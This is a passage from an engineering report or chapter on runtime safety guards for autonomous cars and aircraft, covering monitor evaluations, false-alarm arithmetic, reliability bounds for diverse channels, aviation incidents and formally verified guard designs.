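- The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects images whose brightness, colour saturation, complexity or amount of edges is extreme by the standard of the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor compares values inside the network with those it produced when it detected runways correctly in training.

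The last column of the table follows from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all the images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. On their own, the ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than random rejection, which would have been justified 20% of the time. The OMS monitor did clearly better, but it relies on the inner workings of the network. The ODD monitor is the easiest to verify because it only applies fixed rules to position and attitude.

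This scoring is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the network's intended operating conditions. The network sometimes succeeds outside them. If rejecting any image outside those conditions counted as justified, the monitor would have almost no false alarms.

Dario and colleagues also tested the OOD and OMS monitors on images they had deliberately degraded. In moderate fog, the network was still right on 74% of the images, but the OOD monitor rejected 79% of all images. Its availability cost was 0.679 with light random noise and only 0.184 with heavy noise, although it rejected practically every image in both cases. The figure was lower with heavy noise because the network got so few of those images right that rejecting them discarded few correct answers.

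Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Their figures are for single images, but an aircraft takes many during one approach, so the figures do not show how many landings the monitors would interrupt.

#### Picking out the errors that matter

Most perception errors do no harm. A car that fails to detect a parked van on the far side of the road can usually carry on safely. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) tested whether monitors could pick out the dangerous errors. Five monitors predicted whether an object detector would miss something in images from a large public driving dataset. Four used conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the image contrast, and the fifth guessed. The researchers scored the monitors on all errors, and then only on those that could make the car hit a stopped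 vehicle ahead.

| Monitor | Gain, all errors | Cost, all errors | Gain, hazardous errors | Cost, hazardous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

Only about half a percent of the images contained a hazardous error, so there were few errors to catch, while almost every image could cause a false alarm. The neural network caught most of the hazardous errors but raised about 160 false alarms for each one.

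Salvi and colleagues favour their own monitor, which uses human-readable fuzzy rules, because its availability cost is low. They attribute its lack of gain to the test conditions, since they had already removed those in which the detector was unreliable. But by these measures, a monitor that catches no hazards and still raises false alarms is worse than no monitor.

The comparison is weak evidence because the test images included only about a dozen hazardous errors and the five monitors may not have been tested on the same cases. Gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

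### Why most alarms are false when hazards are rare

A guard can be right on almost every check and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it checks ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and wrongly intervenes on one safe check in a million. If the errors are independent, it raises 0.036 false alarms an hour, or one in about 28 hours. Suppose also that real demands come once in 10,000 hours and the guard catches 99% of them. In 10,000 hours it will raise, on average, 360 false alarms and 0.99 true ones, or about 364 false alarms for each true one.

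In general, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

nf / dc,

where n is the number of checks per hour, f the chance of a false alarm on a safe check, d the number of demands per hour and c the guard's *coverage*, the share of demands it catches. Raising the coverage from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result. To get down to one false alarm for each true one, the designers would have to reduce f from one in a million to about one in 364 million.

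Someone who drove this car for an hour a day would get a false alarm about every four weeks but would need the guard only about once every 27 years, so most owners would never see it do anything useful.

A low false-alarm rate per check can still mean many false alarms an hour. In the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, the guard raised a false alarm on 0.4% to 1% of safe checks. At ten safe checks a second, a rate of 0.6% would produce 216 false alarms an hour.

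### From checks to episodes

Real errors are seldom independent. A radar that mistakes a bridge for a stopped car will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later. If each false detection lasts two seconds, the 360 wrong checks in 10,000 hours fall into 18 runs of 20. With the same error rate per check, the car then makes one needless stop in about 556 hours instead of one in 28, and about 18 for each true alarm instead of 364.

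Errors also cluster by place, which an average over the whole fleet does not show. A commuter who drives under the same bridge twice a day may get a false alarm every time, while most other owners never get one.

Engineers therefore need a rule for when several alarms count as one. Artificial pancreas researchers conventionally count two hazards of the same type within 30 minutes as one. Some guards merge detections as they operate. Under the standards of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, one version of the collision-avoidance system in airliners must keep its advice to the pilots active until a less strict test has come out clear on two consecutive cycles. This prevents a brief flicker in the measurements from producing a second alarm.

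A longer merging period makes any guard appear to have fewer false alarms, because it counts unrelated mistakes as one. The same period has to apply to true alarms, or the ratio compares episodes with individual checks.

Clustering has the opposite effect on missed hazards. In an example from Salvi and colleagues, a car loses track of a stopped vehicle after its detector misses the vehicle in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. A vehicle that is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so a run of 14 misses is much more likely than it would be if misses were independent. A detector that missed one frame in ten at random would almost never miss 14 in a row.

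### When the primary system improves

A better primary system makes the ratio of false to true alarms worse. Suppose it reduces real demands from one in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, and nothing else changes. The guard raises as many false alarms as before, but there are now about 3,640 for each true one. Yet the car is ten times safer, because the guard still misses 1% of demands and there are only a tenth as many. A poor ratio is therefore not enough reason to reject a guard, since its value also depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

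That calculation assumes that coverage and false-alarm rate stay the same when the primary system changes. Terrosi and colleagues tested this assumption. Their primary system was a neural network that learned to drive in CARLA, and their guard was an emergency brake that used lidar and no machine learning. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 simulated trips, with and without the guard.

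Between the second and the fifth version, the network became much safer on its own, but the car as a whole did not:

| Traffic | Measure | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crashes per km without the guard | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal | Coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Normal | Crashes per km with the guard | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km without the guard | 0.69 | 0.51 |
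| Twice as many vehicles | Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km with the guard | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Training can reduce coverage without causing more crashes. Suppose a network creates 100 dangerous situations, and the guard can handle 80 of them. If the network learns to avoid 60 of those 80, the guard's coverage falls from 80% to 50%, but there are still 20 crashes. For crashes to increase, as they did in heavy traffic, the network must also have created more situations that the guard couldn't handle.

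From the first version to the fifth, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 0.8% of safe checks when there were twice as many vehicles, and otherwise stayed roughly the same. Terrosi and colleagues mention that a network might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that set off the brake. Their simulation did not account for crashes that this needless braking might cause.

Further training sometimes did make the car safer with the guard fitted, as the fifth version crashed less often than the first in all four traffic conditions. The difference between the second and fifth versions in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance. The simulated car was very immature, crashing every few kilometres, and the researchers trained only one network. They claim only to have shown that the effect can occur, not how common it is.

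Engineers have to test the network and the guard together again after every update, because the guard's coverage can change. If Terrosi and colleagues had applied the coverage they measured with the second version of the network to the fifth, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic conditions. The actual figure was 0.174. A proof that the guard's software follows its rules remains valid after the network is retrained, but it does not show how many accidents the guard prevents.

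## Deciding whether the guard is worth its false alarms

A guard that raises hundreds of false alarms for each hazard it catches may still be worth having if each false alarm does little harm and a missed hazard would be a disaster. To decide, engineers have to include both false alarms and missed hazards in one calculation. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to do this by extending their analysis of Sizewell B.

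### When one channel may be perfect

They call the two protection systems *channels*. As before, p_A is the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. The simple channel, B, is *possibly perfect*, and p_B is the probability that it is not perfect.

A channel is "perfect" here if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. It may still depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways. A channel that meets every requirement is imperfect if the requirements leave out a danger.

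When either channel can make the system safe, there are four possibilities on any demand:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | Unsafe, in the worst case |

Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst in the last case, namely that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that the system fails is then at most

P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

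The second factor is p_B. The first is simply p_A, since a fault in B has no bearing on whether A fails on this demand. The bound is therefore

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The chance that two ordinary channels both fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same demands. Assessors can rarely estimate that covariance, but they don't need it when one channel is possibly perfect.

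### The doubts that both channels share

The derivation treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but an assessor only has beliefs about them, and one belief can affect the other. If channel A fails in testing, for instance, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the hazard, and so trust channel B less too.

Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into C, the probability that a common cause defeats both channels. They assume that the system is certain to fail if such a cause exists, which gives

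P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the two channels when there is no common cause.

In their example, P_A is 10⁻³ (one in a thousand), P_B is 10⁻² and C is 10⁻⁵. P_A × P_B is also 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of this comes from the common cause, and better channels reduce only the other half. If P_A and P_B both fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵, and the common cause would account for 99.9% of it.

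Assessors are reluctant to accept a much smaller C. In the UK they commonly impose a *claim limit* of around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ and will not accept a lower figure for any system, because they always have some doubt that its requirements are right. Littlewood and Rushby think genuine common causes could plausibly be as rare as 10⁻⁷ in a well-designed system. They use 10⁻⁵ so that C also covers any dependence between the assessor's beliefs.

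Many common causes could make a guard fail along with the autonomous system it protects. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that the guard and a primary sensor might both rely on GPS, or might both perform poorly in the same situations. One remedy they suggest is to give the guard a different type of input data.

#### Where the numbers come from

P_A can be estimated by testing. Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to demonstrate values down to about 10⁻⁴ with randomly chosen test demands, as long as the tests match real operation and passes can be reliably told from failures. The estimate also depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, which few people can state in full. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) presents a method in which the assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several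 ranges. The method then searches for the most pessimistic prediction that fits those beliefs and the test results.

P_B is harder to estimate because it is a judgement about how likely the engineers are to have made any serious mistake. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible after thorough formal analysis, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests proves that the channel is imperfect, and engineers then have to replace it.

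Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that, in the worst case, even an infinite run of successful tests does not increase confidence that the channel is perfect. The channel may instead have a failure probability so small that no failure has happened yet.

They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, which means a failure probability below some small number ε. If p_B is now the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

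P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

In their example, a reactor places about two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect protection system has a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands without failing. But with the earlier values of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², that ε gives a bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, roughly ten times worse than the 10⁻⁵ bound for a possibly perfect channel. Getting close to 10⁻⁵ would require an ε of around 10⁻⁶.

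Another refinement deals with tests that resemble each other. Under a cautious analysis, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in an ordinary system, because the tests may all have exercised the same thing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this does not happen if the system may be free of faults. Its example is a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults.

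Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a way to do without C. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. They describe this as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The result holds however the two beliefs depend on each other, but it leaves a doubt of up to 15% that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, and it could be far higher.

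### Adding the cost of false alarms

The bounds so far cover only missed hazards. To judge the whole system, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results. When either channel can trigger a shutdown, the risk per hour is at most

c₁ × d × (C + P_A1 × P_B1) + c_A2 × F_A2 + c_B2 × F_B2 × P_B2.

The subscript 1 refers to missed hazards and the subscript 2 to false alarms. The terms have these meanings:

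- c₁ is the cost of a missed hazard, and d is the number of demands per hour.
- c_A2 and F_A2 are the cost and hourly rate of false alarms from channel A.
- P_B2 is the probability that channel B is imperfect in a way that causes false alarms. F_B2 is how often it raises them if so, and c_B2 is what each one costs.

Only the first term contains d. If demands arise once in 10,000 hours, d reduces the contribution of missed hazards by a factor of 10,000 but doesn't affect the contribution of false alarms. A reactor channel has only a few chances a year to miss a hazard, but it can raise a false alarm at any moment of normal operation.

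This formula suits a reactor, where both channels wait for something to go wrong. In a car or an aircraft, the primary system works all the time and the guard only watches it. Littlewood and Rushby call this a *monitored architecture*. The primary system has a failure rate, F_A, instead of a probability of failing on demand, and only the guard can raise an alarm. The risk per hour is then at most

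c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2),

where M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed hazards and false alarms caused by equipment that the primary system and the guard share.

In the first half of this formula, even a modest claim about the guard reduces risk substantially. If P_B1 is 10⁻³, the guard cuts the primary system's contribution to missed hazards to a thousandth of what it would be without the guard. The second half is a risk that the guard introduces. To keep that risk acceptable, Littlewood and Rushby want either false alarms that do little harm or a much stronger claim, such as a P_B2 of 10⁻⁶. If testing supports a value of about 10⁻³ for F_B2, a P_B2 of about 10⁻³ may be enough.

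### Why proof does not remove a conservative guard's false alarms

Littlewood and Rushby do not discuss deliberately conservative guards, but their definitions imply that verifying such a guard thoroughly will not get rid of its false alarms. The formula seems to suggest that it would, by making P_B2 tiny.

The value of P_B2 depends on what counts as a false alarm. Suppose an emergency brake is specified to stop for any obstruction within a certain distance, and it stops for an empty cardboard box. If a false alarm is an intervention that violates the specification, this stop doesn't count. P_B2 can then be very small, but the formula leaves out most of the needless stops. If a false alarm is an intervention when no harm would have followed, the guard is certain to raise some, because its designers chose to brake for boxes. P_B2 is then 1, and false alarms cost c₂ × F_B2 an hour, whatever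 engineers have proved about the software.

Littlewood and Rushby write that each condition a guard checks stands in for a real event, and may match that event well in some cases and badly in others. They therefore think that engineers should measure how often the match holds, and that it makes no sense to call it perfect or imperfect.

They illustrate this with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. A monitor checked whether one of the aircraft's data links was working, and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The stalled aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset of the link, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they were trying to recover.

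The monitor did what its designers specified, so proving its software correct would not have prevented the blackout. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, and that the designers should have considered larger changes, such as a fault-tolerant data link.

### A worked comparison

The car in the earlier example had about 360 false alarms and 0.99 true ones in 10,000 hours. Suppose that an unmet demand costs 100,000 units on average, and that a false alarm costs 100 units in lost time, wear and discomfort. The harm that the guard prevents each hour is worth

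0.0001 demands × 0.99 × 100,000 = 9.9 units,

and its false alarms cost

0.036 false alarms × 100 = 3.6 units.

The guard is worth having, by 6.3 units an hour. But if the primary system becomes ten times safer and the guard performs as before, the result changes:

| Units per hour | Original primary system | Ten times safer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the guard prevents | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Cost of false alarms | 3.6 | 3.6 |
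| Net benefit | 6.3 | −2.61 |

The break-even point is one demand in 27,500 hours. The guard is worth using if the number of false alarms per true alarm is lower than the cost of an unmet demand divided by the cost of a false alarm, which is 1,000 here. It is therefore worth using on the original car, which has about 364 false alarms per true alarm, but not on the safer one, which has about 3,640.

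These results depend heavily on how the guard's errors cluster. If the wrong checks come in two-second runs, the car makes only 18 needless stops in 10,000 hours. At 100 units each, they cost 0.18 units an hour, and the guard is worth having even with the safer primary system. Multiplying the error rate per check by the number of checks would lead to the wrong conclusion that the guard is not worth having.

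The example uses average costs, while Littlewood and Rushby use the worst-case cost of each kind of failure, so their formula gives an upper limit on the risk. The average is more useful for deciding whether to fit a guard. The worst result of a needless stop might be a fatal rear-end collision, and an engineer who assigned that cost to every false alarm would reject almost any emergency brake.

### Where the comparison can mislead

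The calculation assumes that enough saved time can make up for an accident, and many people would reject this when the accident kills someone. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures doesn't allow this trade either, since it stays the same however much money or time a less safe design would save.

Under a rule of that kind, engineers compare costs only between designs that meet the safety limit. Suppose a regulator allows one unmet demand per million hours, and the safer primary system would have ten without the guard and 0.1 with it. The guard has to stay, even though it loses 2.61 units an hour by the earlier calculation. The engineers can only look for a cheaper way to meet the limit.

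People who dislike putting a price on an accident can instead calculate how much the guard's false alarms cost for each accident it prevents, then decide whether preventing an accident is worth that much. With the safer primary system, the guard prevents one accident in about 101,000 hours, and its false alarms over that time cost about 364,000 units. Someone who thought 100,000 units too low a value for a life might well accept that cost.

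False alarms can also injure people, as Flight 903 nearly showed. If more than one in 364 of the original car's false alarms caused an accident as bad as those the guard prevents, for example by making the car behind crash into it, the guard would do more harm than good. With the safer primary system, the threshold would be one in 3,640. This test doesn't put a price on lives or time, so even someone who refuses to trade one for the other can use it. Bloomfield and colleagues list "overzealous guards" among the reasons to doubt a safety case, and recommend simulating the wider system early in the design to find such effects. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore or disable a guard, which reduces its benefit.

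The people who put up with a guard's false alarms are often different from the people it protects. A car's owner has to sit through its needless stops, but much of the benefit goes to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. If outsiders received 80% of the 9.9 units, the owner would gain 1.98 units an hour and lose 3.6. The owner would want to switch the guard off, even though its total benefit exceeds the loss.

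Developers can face the same temptation. Uber's one-second delay spared its test car some needless emergency manoeuvres, but people on the road faced part of the risk. This is a reason for someone other than the owner or developer, such as a regulator, to decide when a guard may be switched off. The regulator would also have to consider people who suffer from false alarms without being consulted, such as the driver behind a car that stops for no reason.

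### Proving that the guard works

The benefit side of the calculation assumes that the guard does its job, so someone has to verify it. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, describe how they do this at NASA for drones. They write the proofs in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of an argument mechanically. They first proved a general rule for any system with a primary controller, a switching test and a fallback. According to this rule, the system always stays safe if engineers can show three things:

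1. At the start the system is safe, and either it passes the switching test or it is in a state that the fallback can handle.
2. If the system is safe when the primary controller is in charge, it stays safe until the next check. If it then fails the switching test, it is in a state that the fallback can handle.
3. From any state of that kind, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

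Even when the primary controller is an opaque AI, the second proof needs only limits on what the vehicle can physically do between checks, such as its top speed.

In one example, a drone follows another and has to stay a minimum distance behind it. The fallback slows the follower to a set minimum speed. While working on the proof, the researchers discovered that it holds only if the time between checks is no longer than the follower takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. For a drone that flies at 10 to 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, that limit is two seconds. Flight tests with a faster sensor would probably not have revealed this requirement.

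Another example shows that a guard with a proof can still greatly limit the AI's control. An AI flies a fixed-wing drone inside a circular airspace. When the drone enters a warning band around the edge, the fallback takes over, turns the drone and flies it back towards the centre. The researchers' generous bound makes the band as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. With 30 metres between checks and a turning radius of 60 metres, the band is 150 metres wide. In an airspace with a radius of 500 metres, the AI then controls the drone in only about half of the area.

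The proof guarantees that the drone never leaves the airspace, but it does not limit how often the fallback turns the drone around when the AI was about to turn anyway. In a third example, where a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming one, the researchers also proved that the primary controller can regain control afterwards. Needless interventions can still happen, but this limits the damage they do.

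#### Checking the specification

A proof that a guard meets its specification is of little use if the specification is wrong. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer, extends Lola, a language engineers use to specify monitors for unmanned aircraft. Existing tools can turn a Lola specification into a program that provably follows it, and the extension adds a way to check the specification itself.

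Engineers write down *assumptions* about the monitor's inputs and *assertions* about its outputs. For example, they might assume that the aircraft never tries to land outside its geofence, and assert that the monitor never orders a parachute and a climb at the same time. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the assertions hold for every sequence of inputs that satisfies the assumptions. If the proof fails, the solver produces a sequence that appears to break an assertion, so the engineers can see what went wrong.

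Dauer and colleagues tried this on ten specifications based on interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The people who wrote the specifications had tested them on flight logs and in simulation and believed they were correct. The solver found errors in four of them. It also showed that a fifth specification, which chose the more trustworthy of two sensors, could choose both if they tied.

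One of the errors was in a fuel monitor that was supposed to warn when half, a quarter and a tenth of the fuel remained. It calculated the share of fuel used instead, so it would have raised a false alarm at the start of the flight, when the tank was full, and failed to warn when fuel ran low at the end.

Another monitor checked for a frozen accelerometer by testing whether six readings in a row were identical. The specification used zeros for the missing earlier readings at the start of a flight, so the monitor would have reported a frozen sensor if the first real reading was also zero. The solver found this error because the researchers had asserted that no such warning may occur while the readings keep changing.

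Proof can therefore eliminate some false alarms, if engineers can describe them in terms of the monitor's inputs. It cannot eliminate the one caused by the cardboard box, because the radar's measurements do not distinguish the box from a boulder, so an assertion that the brake never stops for harmless objects would fail.

The solver is also conservative, in that it never accepts a specification that breaks its assertions but sometimes rejects a correct one. This is a good place to tolerate false alarms, because nobody is flying and each one takes up only an engineer's time.

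### The warning that a computer ignored

On 8 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London with four working engines and plenty of fuel. About 11 hours after takeoff, one engine lost power, and a few minutes later another began to fail. The crew opened valves that let the engines share fuel, the second engine recovered, and the aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

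*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), by the UK's air accident investigators, the AAIB, explains that each engine drew fuel from its own inner tank, which a computer was supposed to keep filled from the other tanks. When the first engine failed, its tank was empty and the second engine's tank held about 494 kilograms, but the aircraft still had nearly 27 tonnes of fuel on board.

Two computers managed the fuel, with the healthier one in charge. About eight hours before the engine failed, the computer in charge apparently lost its ability to send commands and warnings. The other did not take over, probably because the system rated its health even lower. A separate checking processor should have detected the missing low-fuel warning and shut down the faulty computer, but a programming error prevented this.

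The aircraft had a backup for this situation. The fuel computer in charge was meant to trigger the main low-fuel warning at 1,000 kilograms. A separate device measured the fuel level and sent a signal when the fuel in either of these two tanks fell to between 704 and 840 kilograms. But the computer that displays warnings to the crew used this signal only if both fuel computers had failed. One of them still appeared to be working, so the crew received no warning.

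The AAIB's account of the logic gives no reason for this rule. Littlewood and Rushby plausibly suggest that the designers adopted it to avoid false alarms. A working fuel computer had data from more sensors than the backup and could judge the fuel level more accurately.

If that was the reason, the designers made a poor trade. A false low-fuel warning would have led the pilots to check their tanks and follow a standard procedure. Without the real warning, they lost one engine and nearly lost a second. The rule would not have prevented many false alarms either. The backup had a lower threshold than the main warning, so in a healthy aircraft the main warning would normally have come first. Letting the backup warning through would have added an alarm mainly when the backup was wrong.

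The rule also made the backup depend on the equipment it was meant to back up. The same flawed judgement about which computers were healthy stopped the fuel transfer and suppressed the warning. This dependence increased M₁, the rate of missed hazards from shared causes in the formula for monitored architectures, and no amount of verifying the backup's own software would have reduced it.

The AAIB recommended that Airbus review the logic so that the backup would trigger a warning whatever the state of the other fuel systems. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2006-0287* (2006) later covered modifications to the fuel control system and the warning computer on this model and a related one.

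Littlewood and Rushby propose that the guard monitor how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead of checking for a low tank. A low tank is a late sign of trouble, and it can also occur when the fuel system is working properly. On this flight, a guard that monitored fuel distribution could have warned the crew hours earlier, and they think it would seldom have raised a false alarm.

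## Reducing false alarms without losing the guarantee

If the A340's designers suppressed the backup fuel warning to avoid false alarms, they gave up the protection it was meant to provide. Many ways of reducing a guard's false alarms have the same flaw. An emergency brake that waits until an obstacle is closer will stop for fewer cardboard boxes, but it will also stop too late for some boulders. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to reduce false alarms that still let the guard act whenever it must.

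### Telling the primary system what the guard will accept

Many false alarms happen because the primary system plans without information about the guard's limits. For example, a self-driving car might plan to pass a parked van with a metre to spare. Its guard perceives the van less precisely, so it requires a margin of a metre and a half. The guard therefore rejects the plan, even though it is safe.

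Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević deal with this disagreement in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. In their design, the primary system and the guard each calculate a *free space*, the area where the car can drive with a sufficiently low risk of collision. A checker lets a planned path through only if it lies entirely inside the guard's free space. Otherwise it blocks the path, and a backup system takes over.

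An ordinary guard could work the same way. Mehmed and colleagues add a channel that sends the guard's free space to the primary system, which then plans only within the area that both classify as free. In the example, the car passes the van at a greater distance, or changes lanes if there isn't room.

A path planned this way passes the check because the shared area lies inside the guard's free space. The channel also cannot lead a working primary system into danger. If the guard wrongly reports an occupied area as free, the primary system's own free space still excludes that area, so the shared area excludes it too.

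#### What the proof establishes

Mehmed and colleagues wrote the design as an abstract model and checked it by *k-induction*. This method proves that a property always holds by showing that it holds in the first k states of a system and that, whenever it holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next. An expert needed less than a month to build the model and the proof, and a laptop checks the proof in seconds.

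The proof compares the design with an ideal system that never fails. As long as the primary system works correctly, the car follows the same path as the ideal system unless part of the guard has failed. The proof assumes that the primary system, the guard's perception and the checker fail independently and that no more than one of them has failed. It also assumes that a failed checker blocks every path. The cases work out as follows:

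| What fails | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The car follows the ideal path |
| The primary system plans an unsafe path | The checker blocks it and the backup takes over |
| The primary system plans a different but safe path | The car follows it |
| The guard's perception marks drivable road as blocked | No path passes and the backup takes over |
| The guard's free space is wrong but still drivable | The car follows a different safe path |
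| The checker | No path passes and the backup takes over |

The fourth case is still a false alarm. The method removes false alarms caused by a conservative model, but a faulty sensor in the guard can still stop the car. The proof does not cover missed hazards, which Mehmed and colleagues leave to diverse design and certification.

The proof also relies on the model's assumption that two working components always leave at least one path acceptable to both. This may fail on real roads. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, the primary system might correctly detect 30 centimetres of clearance on each side while the guard's margins fill the whole gap. The car then cannot continue, even though neither component is faulty.

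#### Less comfort and less separation

Mehmed and colleagues acknowledge that planning in the smaller area can make the ride less comfortable. If a cardboard box lies on the road, the guard's free space excludes it, so the primary system has to go round it or stop, even though it has correctly classified the box as harmless. The guard raises no alarm, but some availability is still lost. However, the car can start a gentle detour well before the box instead of making an emergency stop in front of it. Perception Simplex would let the car drive over the box, but it gives no protection when the primary system is wrong about an object it has detected.

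The channel also makes the two components less separate. A faulty guard can now influence every plan instead of only blocking plans. If its perception keeps reporting phantom obstacles, the car may keep changing lanes to avoid them. The two free spaces must describe the same moment, so the channel needs reliable timing. It must also run only from the guard to the AI, because an AI that could alter the guard's free space could disable the check.

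The method is part of a larger guard in Mehmed's doctoral thesis, *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (2020). That guard checks that a planned path neither hits an obstacle nor leaves the road. Mehmed built a prototype on automotive-grade hardware.

#### Giving the guard evidence to check

Information can also flow from the primary system to the guard. Chow, Richmond and colleagues propose this in *Certified Control* because they believe that a guard with its own simplified perception cannot meet three requirements at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing accidents across a wide range of normal conditions. Avoiding both needless interventions and missed hazards takes sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify.

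In falling snow, some of a lidar's laser pulses bounce off snowflakes close to the car. If a simple guard reacts to a few nearby points, it brakes for snow. If it ignores nearby points unless they make up more than a tenth of the total, it can miss a motorcycle that blocks less than a tenth of the view.

In one design, the primary system does the difficult filtering and gives the guard a *certificate*. For driving straight ahead, the certificate consists of lidar points that the primary system selects from beyond the stopping distance. Each point is evidence that a pulse travelled that far without hitting anything. The guard checks that the points cover the whole lane and are close enough together that no obstacle above a certain size could fit between them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the primary system cannot fabricate points.

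The guard can be simple because checking such evidence is much easier than finding it. Chow and colleagues tested the lidar version on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. Their test shows that the idea can work but is weak evidence of performance on real roads. The guarantee still depends on the sensors. This kind of certificate also would not help with the cardboard box, because the box blocks the pulses just as a boulder would.

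### Putting a milder layer in front of the final guard

Nuclear plants usually have three layers of control. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant starts to leave its normal range, a *limitation system* brings it back without shutting it down. If that fails, the shutdown system stops the reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that only the shutdown system has to guarantee the plant's safety target. The limitation system is valuable because it almost certainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

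They suggest the same arrangement for a car that is about to drive over a cardboard box. A safety system sits between the primary system and the emergency brake. It uses machine learning but has a simpler local model, in which the box is an unclassified obstruction. It detects the box early and changes lanes "just in case", so the car never gets close enough for the emergency brake to react.

Engineers can justify the middle layer with far less evidence than the final guard needs. A few hundred trials are enough to check a success rate of about 90%, whereas checking a failure rate of one in a million would take millions. If the emergency brake alone would stop the car needlessly once in 100 hours, a middle layer that avoids nine out of ten of those stops would reduce the rate to once in 1,000 hours. If the middle layer fails to notice a box, the car brakes unnecessarily, but the final guard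 still provides the same protection.

#### Where the middle layer gets its information

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two main versions. The simpler one combines an assured emergency guard with an action guard that shares the primary system's local model. The action guard can stop the primary system from following another car too closely, so the emergency guard acts less often. But the action guard probably wouldn't help with the box, because the shared model classifies the box as harmless.

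In the other version, two different learned perception systems contribute to a single local model, which both the primary system and the action guard use. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this to separate models, which tend to disagree and cause false alarms. However, combining the systems' outputs can introduce errors into the model, as in the Uber crash. Designers also have to decide what the model should contain when one perception system reports a cardboard box and the other an unknown obstruction. If the model keeps only the cardboard box report, the car will drive towards the box and set off the emergency brake.

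They recommend a more principled way to combine the information, called *predictive processing*, in which the car uses its local model to predict what its sensors will report next and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. In their example, based on a Tesla crash in Taiwan in June 2020, a vehicle the car has been tracking suddenly disappears from view. A slower reasoning process infers that something undetected may be hiding it, such as a white truck against clouds, and the car can change lanes as a precaution. They claim only modest confidence for such a system, which is enough for a middle layer.

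#### Evidence and price

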